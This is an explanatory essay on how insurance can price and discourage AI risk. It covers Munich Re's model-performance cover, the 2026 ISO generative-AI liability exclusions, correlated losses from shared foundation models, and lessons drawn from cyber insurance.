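Suppose a builder could save £40,000 a year by using weld-inspection software, and that product A leads to a £1 million failure once in 20 years on average and product B once in 100 years. The expected losses are £50,000 a year with A and £10,000 with B. An insurer that adds a 40 percent margin would charge annual premiums of £70,000 and £14,000. After paying the premium, the builder would lose £30,000 a year with A and gain £26,000 with B, so it would choose B.

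If the insurer can't tell the products apart and expects half its customers to use each, it has to charge everyone £42,000. At that price neither product is worth using, although B is a good one. A test that identified B would be worth up to £26,000 a year to this builder.

The price also affects a builder's decisions only if the builder has to pay it. Without insurance, a builder with £200,000 in assets can lose no more than that before going bankrupt. Product A then costs it an average of only £10,000 a year and looks profitable, because the victims bear most of the loss. A legal requirement to buy insurance would remove this advantage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on California's AI policy, points out that a company has little reason to insure against the harm it causes if the law doesn't hold it liable.

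### Cover for a model's mistakes

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Staff first examine how the developer built and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use past performance to estimate how likely the model is to do worse than expected. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.

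The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the model's accuracy or errors, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI models and worries that the models will overvalue homes. Coverage limits are modest. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that a joint product from Munich Re and the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic covers up to €15 million. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Munich Re's own limit is $50 million.

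This kind of insurance suits frequent, ordinary errors. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) treat a model's predictions as a portfolio with a statistical error rate, much as a motor insurer treats its drivers. According to the slides, that rate can change if the incoming data change or if the correct answers for the same inputs change. Distribution shift is therefore as much a problem for insurers as for regulators.

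Insurers have a better incentive than the German banks had, because underestimating a risk costs them money. According to the Wall Street Journal article, insurers often test a system in simulation before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit.

But a customer may treat insurance as a substitute for testing. Munich Re tells AI vendors that a guarantee can shorten the sales process by making long customer trials unnecessary, since the outcome is insured. This may be sensible for a bank, whose losses are financial. A hospital that skipped local testing of a sepsis model because it had insurance could receive compensation for failures the tests would have prevented, but its patients would still be harmed.

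### The 2026 exclusions

While specialists sell AI cover, ordinary insurers are preparing to withdraw it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These policies protect businesses against claims for injury and damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

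| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Software that only sorts X-rays arguably falls outside this definition, though a lawyer could call its answer a response. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for other policies. It applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, which would clearly include use of the weld software.

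It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 state-level records of generative AI exclusions were in force by the end of July. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, compiled the count. But a filing lets an insurer exclude AI and doesn't show that it has done so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* later described the rollout as limited.

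Many injuries therefore remain covered. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says driverless-car accidents often fall under ordinary general or product liability insurance. However, CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as finding that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. If so, a builder pays the same premium whether its software is safe or dangerous, and the insurance compensates victims without discouraging risk.

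A blanket exclusion discourages the use of safe and dangerous systems alike. Its defenders see it as a step towards separate, properly priced cover. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the lawyer Darryl Smith says the exclusions help insurers define, price and manage these risks. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, disagrees and plans to advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes the exclusions. As a broker, it represents the companies that would lose cover.

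### Losses that are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's mistake, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These cases vary too much for their average to be useful. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in London's insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

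Shared faults are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 builders, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a £1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay £10 million a year, and claims exceed £20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the builders use the same software and one fault makes them all fail at once, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays £1 billion about once in 100 years and nothing in the other years.

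Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They thought the clearest new problem for insurers was dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Their comparison used insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

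Some harms would exceed any available cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That is 2,000 times Munich Re's $50 million limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the point where damages would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance. The premium can't give it a reason either, because the insurer isn't liable for anything above the limit.

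Contracts can also shift losses from one party to another without reducing them. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The customer bears the rest of the loss, although it can't inspect the model or correct its faults.

Insurance that reduces accidents can still raise total costs. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Customers pay for both policies, because liability insurance raises product prices. Stricter liability could therefore leave them worse off if the reduction in injuries is worth less than the extra insurance costs.

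### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because insurers also excluded computer-related losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover. It became a multibillion-dollar business over about 20 years, but its effect on security is disputed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use its history to argue against relying on insurance for AI safety in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. According to CSIS's summary of their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and they enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

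Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account, in which insurers' caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. But companies also had their own reasons to adopt it as attacks increased, so its spread doesn't show how much difference insurers made.

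Insurers have also promoted safety in ways other than setting premiums. Fire insurers founded the association that writes many American fire codes, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. A published crash test, unlike a private underwriting assessment, also helps people who buy insurance from other companies. But these examples don't separate the effect of insurance from the effects of laws and better engineering.

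CSIS argues that cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, never pooled incident data, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect them. CSIS proposes a federal incident database, which it considers the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on.
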